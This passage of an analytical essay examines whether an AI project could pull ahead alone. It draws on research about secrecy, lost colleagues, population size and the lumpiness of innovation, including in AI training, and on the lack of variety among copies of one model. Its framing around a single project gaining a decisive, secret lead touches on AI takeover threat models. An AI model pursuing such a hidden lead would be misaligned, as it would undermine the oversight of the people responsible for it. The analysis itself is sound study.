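The war delayed journals and stopped meetings at the same time, so the 30 per cent combines lost access with lost contact. The figure is also far from the effect of complete isolation, because an American biochemist could still read British and French research. Losing most of the recent work from one camp slowed these scientists considerably, but they kept making discoveries.

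### Secret patents and public libraries

The United States restricted knowledge more narrowly during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 its Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 of those submitted for patents. These included radar equipment, codes and synthetic materials. Anyone who disclosed one risked two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945.

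*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, apparently because other inventors had missed the chance to build on them. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of the paper, reports that secret patents filed in 1945, most of which stayed secret for less than a year, received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. This comparison is rough at best, since inventors may have been working on different things in those two years.

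We also cannot attribute all of the missing inventions to missing documents. The orders delayed patent rights and kept some products off the market, and competitors normally learn from products as well as from patents. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. They may have found it unprofitable to work on things they could not sell.

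The orders did keep the inventions hidden. New terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other publications until the war ended. This does not establish the earlier assumption that outsiders do not make a secretive group's discoveries themselves, because an outsider who made the same discovery during the war and tried to patent it would probably have received a secrecy order too.

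Opening up access has had effects of a similar size. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read patents usually had to visit a library that held copies, and from 1975 the Patent Office greatly expanded its network of such libraries. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger found that after a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 per cent relative to similar regions, and local inventors made more use of ideas from far away. This is hard to explain if people learn little from patents, as some legal scholars suspect. They are doubtful because, as Gross notes, lawyers have reasons to draft patents vaguely and inventors have reasons not to read them.

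The best-known opening of knowledge came in 1956, when the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger and three colleagues, 2020) compares the number of later inventions that built on Bell's patents with the number that built on similar patents belonging to other owners. An earlier version reported a 17 per cent increase in inventions building on Bell's patents over the first five years, mainly from small and young companies. There was no increase in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut its competitors out of the market.

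Anyone could already read Bell's patents before 1956, so the settlement mostly gave people permission to use the ideas in them. A company that had read everything might still lack this permission, but that legal obstacle would not mean it needed other people to help it think.

### Losing a colleague

Scientists' deaths are a better test than wars of how much contact between scientists matters. When a scientist dies, her colleagues lose her conversation, her criticism and any discoveries she would have made, but they can still read her papers.

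*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the co-authors of 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly. It matched each co-author with someone who had a similar record and had worked with a leading scientist who was still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Losing the papers they would have written with the dead scientist explains only part of this fall, because their output with other people also fell by about 5 per cent.

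The losses were largest, at about 12 per cent, among co-authors who had worked on the most similar problems. Co-authors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Those who had only ever appeared in the middle of the author list, which in the life sciences usually means a minor role, lost nothing. Losses were larger when the scientist who died had been heavily cited, but not when the scientist had been well funded. These patterns fit a loss of ideas better than a loss of patronage, although Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that some of the dead scientists had used their influence with journal editors to help their friends.

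A fall of 5 to 8 per cent is large for the loss of one colleague. But these colleagues were exceptional, and we cannot estimate the effect of total isolation by multiplying that figure by the number of people a researcher knows.

Nearby colleagues seem to matter much less. In 1933 the Nazi government began expelling Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13 to 18 per cent of all researchers, according to Onozuka's (2012) Japanese review of a study by Fabian Waldinger. One department could lose more than half its staff while another in the same university lost nobody.

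Waldinger used this unevenness in *Peer effects in science*, which followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians in German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared those who lost many colleagues with those who lost few or none. He found no evidence that losing local colleagues, even very distinguished ones, reduced the output of those who stayed.

This seriously challenges the view that scientists depend on nearby colleagues. Two effects may have cancelled out, since a chemist who lost a brilliant colleague might also have gained that colleague's laboratory. But the result agrees with the study of sudden deaths, in which distance made no difference either. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors, and that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, who have not yet built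 up a network outside their own university.

Together, the two studies suggest that established scientists benefit from a few people who work on closely related problems, wherever those people live. An agent would not need a whole scientific community around it to get the same benefit.

### Closing the saloons

Inventors outside universities had fewer formal ways to meet. In early twentieth-century America, many of them were machinists, carpenters and other skilled workers who talked about their trades in saloons after work. Some saloons had names such as "Mechanics' Exchange". In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) studied how patenting changed when states banned alcohol and the saloons closed.

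Many counties had already banned alcohol before their state did, so the state law changed little there. Andrews compared them with counties in the same state that had long allowed alcohol and had voted to keep it legal. Patenting had followed similar trends in the two groups before the state law. Afterwards, it fell by 8 to 18 per cent in the counties that lost their saloons, relative to those that were already dry. In his main sample, the drop was about 3.7 patents a year per million people, from an average of 24.

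The ban also changed how much people drank, and it could have hurt local business. Andrews tested both explanations and found that neither accounted for the fall in patenting. Patenting fell less among women, who rarely went to saloons, and in counties with more churches, barber shops and restaurants, where people could meet instead.

The ban left the same people living in the same places, so it is a fairly clean test of the effect of contact. It is imperfect because a few saloons doubled as lending libraries and many had the neighbourhood's first telephone, so some customers lost access to information as well as company.

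Patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years. By then inventors had found other places to talk, so the recovery does not show that they could do without conversation. Inventors in the affected counties also became more likely to work with new partners, and with them they patented in new fields. Contact seems to have influenced what people invented for longer than it influenced how much they invented.

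Andrews points out that losing the saloon reduced patenting by about as much as losing a leading co-author reduced a scientist's output. The saloon must have accounted for far more of a person's conversations than one co-author did, so each saloon conversation probably contributed much less.

### Who takes over when a leader dies

Scientists' sudden deaths hurt the people who had worked with them, but do not necessarily hurt science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whole fields of research instead of individual co-authors. They identified 452 leading life scientists who had died while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had recently worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

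| Papers in the subfield by | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| The scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2%, but uncertain |

The count leaves out the dead scientist's own papers. The uncertainty in the last row runs from a fall of about 1 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent, so the death of a leader did not noticeably shrink the field. The newcomers' contribution kept growing, and after five years it fully made up for what the collaborators no longer produced.

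The new papers were especially likely to be among the most cited in medicine and biology, and they drew on different earlier research. Most of the extra work came from people in other fields, not from the dead scientist's established competitors.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The leading scientists do not seem to have used their influence over grants or journals to block them. Even so, outsiders were slower to arrive where the dead scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

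This is strong evidence that a field does not depend on contact with any one person, however eminent. It also suggests that a close circle of collaborators can hold a field back by discouraging other approaches. But the outsiders could take over only because they already existed and had been thinking about different things. An agent that did all of a field's research would have no outsiders to replace its worn-out ideas, unless it could somehow produce different lines of thought itself.

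Losing scientists harms research more than losing contact with them. A university department that loses its best scientists will publish less even if the remaining staff work as well as before. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared how a department's output changed after the Nazis dismissed its scientists and after Allied bombs damaged its buildings. Iaria and colleagues cite this work for the conclusion that people matter more than physical capital in producing science. This suggests that better equipment would not have made up for the lost scientists, but it does not show whether a machine could replace them.

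### How many minds a population needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the number of minds matters for much simpler technology too. He calls a population whose members learn from one another a collective brain. A larger population tries more things and is more likely to contain someone who can learn a difficult skill properly before the last expert dies.

Henrich set out a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In every generation, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most of them do worse than the original, but a few do better, by luck or because they think of an improvement. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

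change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. (The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the distribution.) Skill improves if the best of the N copies more than makes up for the typical loss. The smallest population that can keep a skill going is therefore

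N = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is three times β, 12 people are enough to maintain the skill. At nine times β, it takes about 4,600 people, and at ten times, about 12,400. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping the easy ones.

Tasmania is Henrich's main example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and only about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than Aboriginal people on the mainland. Bone tools and fish bones are found at older Tasmanian sites but disappear from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich argues that the islanders were too few to maintain the skills for making bone tools and fishing. Other researchers think they gave up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their effort, in which case they had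 not lost any knowledge they still wanted.

It's hard to settle this from one island, so in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

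Population and the number of kinds of tool are loosely related. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds. Bigger islands may also have more varied places to fish, which could partly explain the relationship. Hawaii had very little contact with other societies and still had the most kinds of tool. A large enough population may therefore do well without outsiders, which would count against claim 2 as a general rule.

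Laboratory experiments avoid differences in geography. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and let them see how others in their group had made theirs. Nets were much harder to make, and the smaller groups were more likely to lose the ability to make them. The larger groups also improved their arrowheads more often.

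However, a group of 16 also made eight times as many attempts as a group of two, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether two people with eight times as long to practise would have done as well. That question matters for any agent that could make up for a lack of colleagues by working faster.

In a later experiment, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd varied who could see whose work. Groups did better when their members saw only some of the others' results. When everyone could see everything, people soon settled on the same approach and missed the better solutions that came from combining different ones. The outsiders who revived a field after its leader's death may have had the same advantage, since they had not spent years following the leader.

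### The dispute over population size

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected Henrich's explanation of prehistory. Their first objection is that the model assumes learners can find and copy the best person in the whole population, but in many small societies children learn mostly from their parents. If a boy learns to make canoes only from his father, the number of other canoe-makers doesn't affect what he learns.

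Their second objection is that the evidence does not fit. In several comparisons of hunter-gatherer societies, larger populations did not have more complex tools. The risk of running out of food often predicted tool complexity better than population size did, perhaps because people put more work into their equipment when failure is more dangerous.

Henrich, Boyd, Derex, Kline and five others replied the same year. They argued that larger populations also have an advantage in models with other assumptions about learning. They added that a headcount is the wrong measure for groups on a continent, because such groups trade with and learn from their neighbours, so a band of 200 people may belong to a population of many thousands.

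The reply is convincing about continents, and it explains why islands make a better test. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always answer an example of a small group with complicated tools by saying that the group had neighbours, and there are few isolated islands to test the theory on. The experiments show that group size can matter under suitable conditions, but not how much it mattered in Tasmania.

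Only part of Henrich's equation would still apply to a modern agent. The term α is large when people learn skills by watching others and have no other record of them. A computer file copies perfectly, so an agent that stored its methods as software would have an α of zero, and even the smallest population could keep what it knew. The agent would still need variation to improve. If every attempt came out the same, β would also be zero, and making more attempts would not help.

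## Whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones

Innovation is lumpy to the extent that its value comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The lumpier it is, the further ahead one lucky attempt can put an agent. If most of the value comes from small advances, an agent has to find most of them itself or copy them to get ahead.

Suppose a hundred equal projects are working towards a thousandfold improvement, and each is equally likely to make any given discovery. If the improvement takes two steps of about 32-fold each, a particular project has only a 2 per cent chance of making either of them, but whichever project makes one will be 32 times as effective as the rest for as long as it keeps the secret. If the improvement takes 100 steps of about 7 per cent each, the average project makes one, and there is practically no chance that any project will make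 the 50 it needs to get 32 times ahead.

### Hanson's claim and his test

Hanson argues against a local explosion on the premise that innovation comes mostly in small advances, in AI as elsewhere. He thinks people usually find these advances through practice rather than theory. He accepts that one innovation can transform a single product, but a country makes so many products that each innovation changes it much less. Countries therefore grow more steadily than firms. He expects a system with human-level ability across the whole economy to resemble a country in this respect.

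In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations as a test, reasoning that if a field's progress came in fewer, larger steps, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers. Researchers had already found that when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looked almost the same in most fields. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look like other fields, but did not check.

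The test is limited because nearly all fields could have the same citation curve either if their progress is equally lumpy or if citations do not reflect differences in lumpiness. Hanson considered a version of this problem, in which people cite papers according to their rank, so the year's best paper gets the same multiple of the average citation count whether it is a modest advance or an enormous one. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more direct.

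One of his readers raised another problem, which is that citations could make work look gradual even though its result arrived all at once. The reader's example was the first nuclear bomb. Many separate improvements went into it, and none of them produced an explosion alone. Together they took the largest possible yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson proposed the test after an argument about AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side because the program had a simpler design than its predecessor and did better without centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game. DeepMind also had not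 needed specialised parts from many other companies.

Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that outperformed people at particular jobs. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these, and still thought a broad system would need many tools in complicated combinations. He also compared the program to one large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

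The progress of earlier Go programs gives Hanson some support. They had improved by about one stone, the unit of handicap, each year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. But AlphaGo Zero came two years later and was much stronger, so this comparison does not settle the argument.

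Other games and software also improved fairly gradually. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements. Progress was less even for a program that played the board game Arimaa, which gained about 400 rating points in the year before it beat the human champion. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many small ones supplied the rest.

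### Skewed values and large totals

The value of patents seems at first to contradict Hanson. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the most valuable 10 per cent of innovations in their samples captured between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns. Ariel Pakes had earlier estimated the value of patents from whether their owners kept paying the fees to renew them. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* gives his results for three countries:

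| Country | Share of value held by the top 10% of patents | Share held by the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| France | 69% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 56% | 3% |
| Germany | 47% | 7% |

In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Leonid Kogan and colleagues instead estimated the value of patents from how share prices responded when American companies received them. They again found that the values were very skewed. When a company received several patents on the same day, they divided the gain equally among the patents, so they may have understated how much the values vary.

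A skewed distribution of patent values is compatible with most value coming from small steps. In this invented industry, both are true:

| Improvements | Number | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major patents | 10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Useful patents | 90 | $1 million | $90 million |
| Minor patents | 900 | $100,000 | $90 million |
| Unpatented changes | 20,000 | $20,000 | $400 million |

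The top 10 per cent of patents account for 68 per cent of the value of all patents, about the same share as in France. But improvements worth $100,000 or less account for 72 per cent of the industry's total gain, mostly through unpatented changes. The most valuable patent accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the total.

A single advance also counts for less when an economy has more of them. Suppose the share of patents worth more than v is proportional to v^(−1.5). The most valuable 10 per cent then account for about 46 per cent of the total value, close to the German figure. The most valuable of 1,000 patents typically accounts for about 4 per cent of the total, and the most valuable of a million for about 0.4 per cent. This supports Hanson's comparison between products and countries if each advance adds its value separately. One method that improved thousands of products would count for much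 more.

Even then, other firms would have to adapt the method to their own products. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* examines how firms did this with the World Wide Web and mobile phones. Incremental adaptations were spread widely across regions, industries and firms. Success with more novel uses was rare but produced the largest gains.

### Small improvements inside companies

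In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander traced falling costs at Du Pont's rayon plants to particular technical changes. At most of the plants, minor changes, which patents tend to miss, together reduced costs by more than major ones did. But many of the minor changes built on earlier major ones, and might have run out without them.

Hollander's result supports claim 3, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. But the improvements Hollander studied all took place in one company's plants, so the result also fits the slower route to dominance that claim 3 leaves open.

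In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied the whole American economy between 1983 and 2013 and concluded that most growth came from established firms rather than new ones, and from improvements to existing products rather than entirely new products. Firms contributed more to growth by improving their own products than by taking over a competitor's market with a better version.

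The study inferred this from how many jobs firms gained and lost, and didn't observe the innovations directly. If new inventions constantly displaced old ones, more firms should have grown or shrunk dramatically. But improving an existing product can be a large step, as when a carmaker replaces petrol engines with electric motors. The study therefore supports the claim that established firms produce much of growth more strongly than the claim that their advances are small.

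Large and small advances may also depend on each other. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including AI benchmarks, protein structures and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, long periods without a new record alternated with bursts of new records. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took to arrive.

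Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which people sometimes try a completely new solution and otherwise refine the best existing one, part by part. Each successful refinement moves the search to another part, where further improvements may be easy to find. In this model, going from 1,000 attempts to a million raises the number of records about 500-fold, whereas it would only about double if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution.

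Their data show when each record was broken but not by how much, so they do not measure whether progress came in small or large steps. But the model suggests how one large advance could produce a larger lead than its initial value implies. A project that kept the advance secret could also make the easy refinements before anyone else knew where to look for them.

### Where gains in AI training came from

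The best direct evidence on whether AI progress comes in small or large steps concerns the efficiency of training language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to work out which changes were responsible.

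They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the switch to a new type of network, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

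The new network was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the older LSTM at a range of sizes. For each, they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = aC^(−α),

where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing used to train it, and a is a constant. The 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra computing reduced the Transformer's error faster. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. On these fits, using ten times as much computing roughly doubles the advantage.

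A second change concerned how developers divided computing between larger models and more training text. Guidance from 2020 had favoured larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the effects of both changes to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
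|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. This is a much lumpier pattern than Hanson expected. By his standard, the Transformer is a good candidate for a second large advance close to AlphaGo Zero.

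These results also show how one large advance can look like a stream of small ones. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. Measured efficiency could therefore rise steadily for years while developers only apply an old discovery on larger computers.

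### How far to trust the 88 per cent

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments used very small models. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results to training runs about 100,000 times as large. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the fit at the tested scale, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two main changes still provided most of the gain, so their share is more reliable than the total.

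The reconstruction also falls short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5. If many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two main changes' share would fall from 88 to about 72 per cent. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found 7-fold or even 20-fold gains from mixture of experts at large scale, far more than the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Including these figures would make progress depend on three large changes instead of two.

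Whether the Transformer was a single step is also debatable, because it combined several existing ideas, such as attention, a method for picking out the relevant words in a passage. The comparison with the LSTM measures the combined effect of these ideas, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data, which is a more serious gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text. Their tests also began after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so they left out the largest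 change in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

Better data could come from one clever method or from thousands of small corrections. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) emphasises the enormous amount of work that went into improving data. Developers have moved from nearly random web pages to large quantities of artificial mathematics, code and test questions. This work fits Hanson's picture of many small steps better than the Transformer does. But Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements. One system might therefore find many small steps by itself, if it had enough computers to run the tests.

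None of these experiments covers the later stage of training, in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought thinks this stage probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. If so, it was another large advance, but nobody has measured its contribution as carefully as the Transformer's.

Overall, the evidence is fairly good that a few changes dominated progress in model design, and much weaker for AI as a whole.

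### Why a large advance may not help a small project

The largest advances in AI helped projects with large computers the most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer using a tiny amount of computing, 10^16 operations, might have gained only about 20-fold from all the changes they considered. Such a developer could have dismissed the Transformer as a modest improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and similarly found that the largest ones needed a great deal of computing to develop and test.

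*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms increase an AI system's abilities only if it has enough computing power for training to make use of them. Automated researchers could then discover a far better algorithm and still have to wait for more computers. In that case, progress in a few large steps would favour a company that was already large over the small project in Hanson's local explosion.

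A large advance gives a lasting lead only if it is hard to copy. Google published the Transformer, and DeepMind published its advice on balancing model size and training data, so competitors could use both. Secrecy might have delayed those competitors, but a leak can end a lead that depends on a single idea.

Suppose a leader is 32 times as effective as its competitors, who take a year on average to learn each of its secrets, with the same chance of learning it at any moment. If the lead comes from one large secret, it has a 63 per cent chance of disappearing within a year. If it comes from 50 independent secrets worth 7 per cent each, competitors will have learned about 32 of them by then, but the leader will still be about three and a half times as effective. A lead built from many small advances may therefore last longer, although large advances make it easier to get ahead.

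Competitors may also understand an advance without being able to use it. Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's private expertise. An advance that works best on very large computers is partly protected from competition, because smaller competitors gain little from copying it.

But large competitors have the computers and may discover the advance themselves. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a bad first version would clearly beat an LSTM at the scale developers now use. Someone would probably notice it before long. An advance whose benefits grow with scale therefore becomes harder to keep exclusive as other companies buy more computers.

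## Whether copies of one AI system can replace many different people

A company that wanted to find thousands of small advances by itself would need many researchers. If an AI system could do research, the company could get them by running more copies. But growth models count researchers without measuring how different they are. Unlike a million people, who differ in training, experience and surroundings, a million copies of one system start out identical, so they may keep finding the same things.

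### What another copy adds

If nothing else changes, multiplying the number of copies by 100 multiplies the flow of new ideas by 100^λ, where λ is the duplication exponent from the idea production function:

| λ for copies | New ideas from 100 times as many copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times as many |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as many |

Suppose that one copy working alone is as productive as one person. If λ is 0.5 for copies and 1 for people, a million copies will find only as many ideas as a thousand people. A low λ makes automated research more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because the owner might still prefer the copies if they were cheap enough.

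The variety of the copies also affects whether automated research speeds up. In the earlier calculation, growth accelerated if ε = λ + φ − 1 was above zero. With the figure of φ = 0.8 for computer chips, λ for copies must be above 0.2. With the figure of φ = −2 for the whole economy, λ would have to be above 3, so doubling the number of copies would have to produce more than eight times as many ideas. Variety could therefore determine whether research speeds up in a field like chip design, but not in the economy as a whole.

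### Repeated ideas and missing ideas

Copies of one AI system may waste effort by repeating one another's ideas, or they may all miss the same ideas. Adding more copies can make up for the wasted effort, but it can't supply ideas that none of them would ever have.

In an invented example, a problem has 100 possible approaches and each researcher tries one. People choose independently and are equally likely to pick any approach. Among the copies, 80 per cent pick the same approach, and the rest choose at random from the other 99. On average they try this many:

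| Researchers | Approaches tried, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 people | 63 |
| 100 copies | 19 |
| 1,000 copies | 87 |
| 100 copies, each assigned a different approach | 100 |

Copies could cover the possible approaches better than people do if their owner assigned them different ones, since human researchers usually choose their own projects and often race for the same result. Copies could also share results instantly, so none would spend time on an approach another had already ruled out. But an owner can assign only the approaches that someone has thought of. If the system would never think of 30 of the 100 approaches, even a million copies will try at most 70.

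Shared blind spots also make copies worse at checking work. Suppose N reviewers average their judgements of a result, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. Together they are as accurate as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth only ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research into AI safety could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result.

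### How varied AI ideas are

A single idea from an AI system can look original to an expert. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote research ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. However, ratings of single ideas do not measure variety, because a thousand copies of a model could all propose the same new idea.

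Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this kind of repetition. They gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

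That comparison exaggerates the repetition, because two metaphors about time share a subject even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when their ideas differed, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject doesn't explain all of the repetition.

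Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study compares the models' answers with a sample of human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

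Asking the models to avoid obvious answers helped somewhat. With the most effective instructions, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructions may therefore reduce repetition without producing many of the missing ideas, but this is uncertain because many of the new answers were too hard to classify.

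*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed, as work with AI moved towards areas with plenty of data.

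We cannot conclude that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists may have adopted it sooner. The narrowing also came from people's choices about where to use their tools. A company could assign its copies to neglected topics, though they would find less data there. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel as well as more cited. This is compatible with the narrowing, since each paper may combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group cover fewer topics.

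### Five agents and 28 people

Studies of variety do not show whether AI systems need it to do good research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in work connected with the AI company Anthropic. They chose ten common faults in language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent read the others' results, proposed a method, wrote the program and trained the small model for about half an hour, then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours.

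The comparison group was 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence that agents can cheaply try many reasonable methods than that their ideas are better than people's.

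The agents' methods were not very varied: 98 per cent of those for sycophancy and 95 per cent of those for power-seeking behaviour used the same basic kind of training. Yet the scores kept improving, and agents that explored more widely did no better. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either, even when each of the five got a different one. The agents could evidently vary their approach more than they usually did, because when a separate AI judge rejected methods that were not novel enough, they found more novel ones that scored at least as well. However, these did worse on a broader test of sycophancy.

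Some evidence also suggests that sharing results helps. When the five agents working on sycophancy could not read one another's results, their best method closed 17.1 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. When they could, their best method closed 23.3 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be luck.

These results don't give a value for λ, because the main experiment always used five agents. If fifty agents had done hardly better than five, λ would have been close to zero here, even if the agents had far outperformed people. Variety may also have mattered little because the task was well defined, and the agents could draw on published methods and got a score soon after each attempt.

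### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics offers a broader test. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other fields, largely the work of one unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

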